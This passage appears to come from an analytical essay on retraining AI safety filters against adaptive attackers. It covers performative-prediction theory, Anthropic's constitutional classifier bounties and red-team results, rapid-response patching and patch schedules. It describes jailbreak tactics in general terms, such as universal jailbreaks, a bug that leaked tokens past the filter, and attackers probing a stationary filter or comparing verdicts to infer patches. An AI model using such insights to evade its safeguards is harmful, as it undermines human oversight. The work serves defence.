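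Smaller updates help only when the filter swings back and forth across the stable point. If the team moves the filter halfway to the new average each time, its distance from the stable point shrinks by a factor of ten per round when k = −1.2, but still grows by 10% per round when k = 1.2. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that retraining by single gradient steps converges under the same condition, ε < γ/β.

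The condition is looser if some of the data don't react. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data is unaffected by the classifier, the factor per round shrinks to (1 − α) times its former value. With half of the data unaffected, k = 1.2 acts like k = 0.6 and the filter settles. Here α refers to the training data, where the unaffected share is probably smaller than in traffic. Most traffic to a deployed filter is harmless and probably reacts little, but a blue team usually gives attacks far more weight in training than they have in traffic.

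### How a determined attacker breaks the condition

The sensitivity condition rules out sudden jumps in the distribution of attacks, but attackers have good reason to switch suddenly. In the two-family game, well-informed attackers all choose family B if the filter watches A 51% of the time, and all choose A if it watches A 49% of the time. An arbitrarily small change in the filter around 50% can therefore move the whole distribution, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

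Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a jump leaves no stable point. We can read θ as a filter's strictness on some topic, from 0 to 1. Attackers give up on the topic if θ is at least ½ and return if it is lower. The loss is (y − θ)², where y is 1 if attacks arrive and 0 if they don't. When θ is 1, the attacks vanish from the log, so the team retrains the filter to 0. The attacks then return, and the team retrains it to 1. This cycle repeats, with a loss of 1 every time. Holding θ at ½ would deter the attackers at a loss of ¼, but a team that fits its filter to the log would never choose it.

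The theorem also assumes that the same classifier always leads to the same data, whenever the team deploys it. New tools and new attackers break this assumption. If k is 0.5 but m rises by 1 every round as attackers get better tools, the filter never settles. After the early rounds, it trails the latest attacks by 2 on the scale, however long the team keeps retraining.

Strong convexity fails for most neural networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the original assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues show that none of these assumptions can simply be dropped, by constructing for each one a case where retraining never converges without it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without strong convexity, but under different assumptions about how the data change in response to the model.

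A blue team can add curvature to the loss by penalising large parameters, but the filter may then settle because it underreacts. In the scalar example, adding ½θ² to the loss halves the value of θ that each refit produces. With k = 1.2, θ now converges to 1.25, while the attacks average 2.5.

Real teams also work from samples. The number of items per round that guarantees an error of at most δ grows like (1/δ)^d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving δ multiplies this number by about 1,000. Real filters may need far less data than this upper bound, but text has thousands of features, which makes the bound too large to offer any practical assurance.

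### A stable filter may not be the best one

Retraining treats the incoming data as given, so it doesn't account for any benefit from discouraging the worst attacks. In the scalar example with m = 1 and k = 0.5, suppose that attacks with higher z do more damage, which adds ½z to the loss. The refit doesn't change, because no choice of θ alters attacks that have already arrived. Leaving aside random variation, the filter still settles at θ = 2, where the attacks average 2 and the loss is 1. At θ = 1, the attacks would average only 1.5. The filter would fit them less well, but the loss would be 0.875, the lowest possible.

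Perdomo and colleagues call the best such choice the performative optimum. When people adapt strategically to a classifier, it is the choice made by a leader, who moves first and anticipates their response. The gap between this optimum and a stable point is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. If attackers barely react, the two nearly coincide, but if they react strongly, the bound is too loose to be useful.

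In a zero-sum game against attackers who always find the strongest reply, a stable filter is as good as any other, because neither side can gain by changing its strategy. When attackers have goals of their own, a stable filter may not be the best one, so a blue team should be wary of removing a protection merely because the attack it blocks no longer appears in the log.

### Anthropic's filters in 2025

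Anthropic fine-tunes its classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. To cover a new threat, developers can edit the list and generate new data instead of waiting to collect enough real attacks.

The bounty programme for the 2025 prototype invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 of them were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure that is partly self-reported. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it.

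An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of an automated set of held-out attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. The red-teamers in the programme never attacked this version. The paper's two main claims, resistance to thousands of hours of human effort and tolerable refusal rates, therefore apply to different filters.

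Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, as The Decoder reported. According to an unofficial study page on Constitutional Classifiers, it drew 339 participants, and the system withstood their attacks for five days. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also acknowledges one universal jailbreak.

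The software developer Simon Willison objected that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that a novice would need reliable help with many steps of a weapons project. If each of ten independent steps had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time. But attackers can retry and combine attacks, so the steps are not really independent. Willison's criticism is right for any harm that takes only one answer.

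### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it answered more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost of filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
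| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system first uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. It then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language-model filter and combines the two scores. The probe's mistakes and the filter's are more independent than those of two separate filters, which helps explain why a system that uses less compute can be at least as robust.

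Cost clearly fell a lot, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. The system tested with 198,000 queries had one vulnerability, and at the rate of the two-stage system in the third row we would expect 1.7, so the difference is weak evidence that either is better. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which is stronger evidence of improvement. However, much of the test also changed between systems. The systems protected different models, and for the last two Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000.

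Anthropic also compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The production figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking it. This is a safe way to estimate false alarms, but it can't show how attackers would respond to the new filter, because they were still facing the old one.

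### Retraining from one observed attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new attacks and block each family soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a filter that resists everything. In its strongest method, a language model takes one successful attack and writes about 1,000 similar ones with different harmful goals. The developers then fine-tune the filter on these and on harmless requests, and reset its threshold to keep the old refusal rate.

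With one example from each of six attack families, this method cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen. Repeating the observed attacks without the generated examples left an average success rate of 12%, compared with 1.3% for the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants themselves, so their test doesn't cover an attacker who studies the updated filter and searches for its new weaknesses. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives another reason for caution, because in its early experiments the gains from fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. Those experiments fine-tuned the protected model instead of a separate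 filter, which may account for some of the difference in results.

The approach also assumes that somebody notices the successful attacks. Access to Anthropic's programme for security professionals normally requires users to let the company retain data for misuse monitoring, although Help Net Security describes a temporary exception for some organisations. Peng and colleagues expect the approach to work better when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, because developers then have time to patch.

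### Patch continuously or release on a schedule?

There is little public evidence on how often developers update their filters, and neither of Anthropic's papers on these filters gives a schedule. Testing continues between versions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records that one bounty ended in May 2025 and another began the same day on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of publicly posted universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested prototypes of the 2025 system, and it and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested versions of the 2026 one. The papers acknowledge the testers but don't give their attack rates, so outsiders can't tell whether government testers found later versions harder to break.

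Continuous patching clearly stops new attacks sooner than scheduled releases do. Suppose that attackers use a new attack 20 times a day and the developer notices it after two days. If the developer patches it one day later, the attack is used 60 times. If the developer waits for a release every 30 days, the wait after noticing averages 15 days and the attack is used 340 times on average. Waiting does more harm when several attackers find the same hole independently. Anthropic has made a similar judgement about ordinary software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company expects different models to find the same bugs increasingly often. However, retraining a classifier may change its verdicts on unrelated items, whereas a software fix can often leave everything else unchanged.

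Each patch therefore needs regression tests, which check that the new version still does what the old one did. False alarms are easier to test for, because a large developer can draw enough requests from its logs. Measuring a refusal rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 190,000 independent requests. Replaying old attacks is also quick, and Anthropic keeps about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work never entered the training data. But replaying them can't find new weaknesses, and no team could repeat the human test of the production system, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, for a daily patch.

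The tests should cover the whole system as well as the classifier. In the 2025 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak succeeded only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the output. Frequent releases make such errors more likely.

The schedule also affects what an attacker learns from querying the filter. When a small patch changes a few verdicts, an attacker who compares them with earlier results may be able to infer what the developer has just noticed. A large release is harder to interpret because it mixes many changes. But a filter that stays the same for months gives attackers a stationary target, and the attacker that Guo and colleagues trained against a frozen model kept improving throughout training. Frequent patches disrupt this search only if they affect the vulnerability the attacker is exploring. The one high-risk vulnerability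 in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find, and one person could do that much work within a week.

Combining the two schedules is probably better than using either alone. Peng and colleagues tested text-matching rules that a language model wrote from one example per attack family. The rules cut the success rate of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but were much weaker than a retrained filter on unseen variants. A developer could check such a rule for false alarms, add it within hours, and keep it until a retrained filter has passed the full set of tests with new human attackers.
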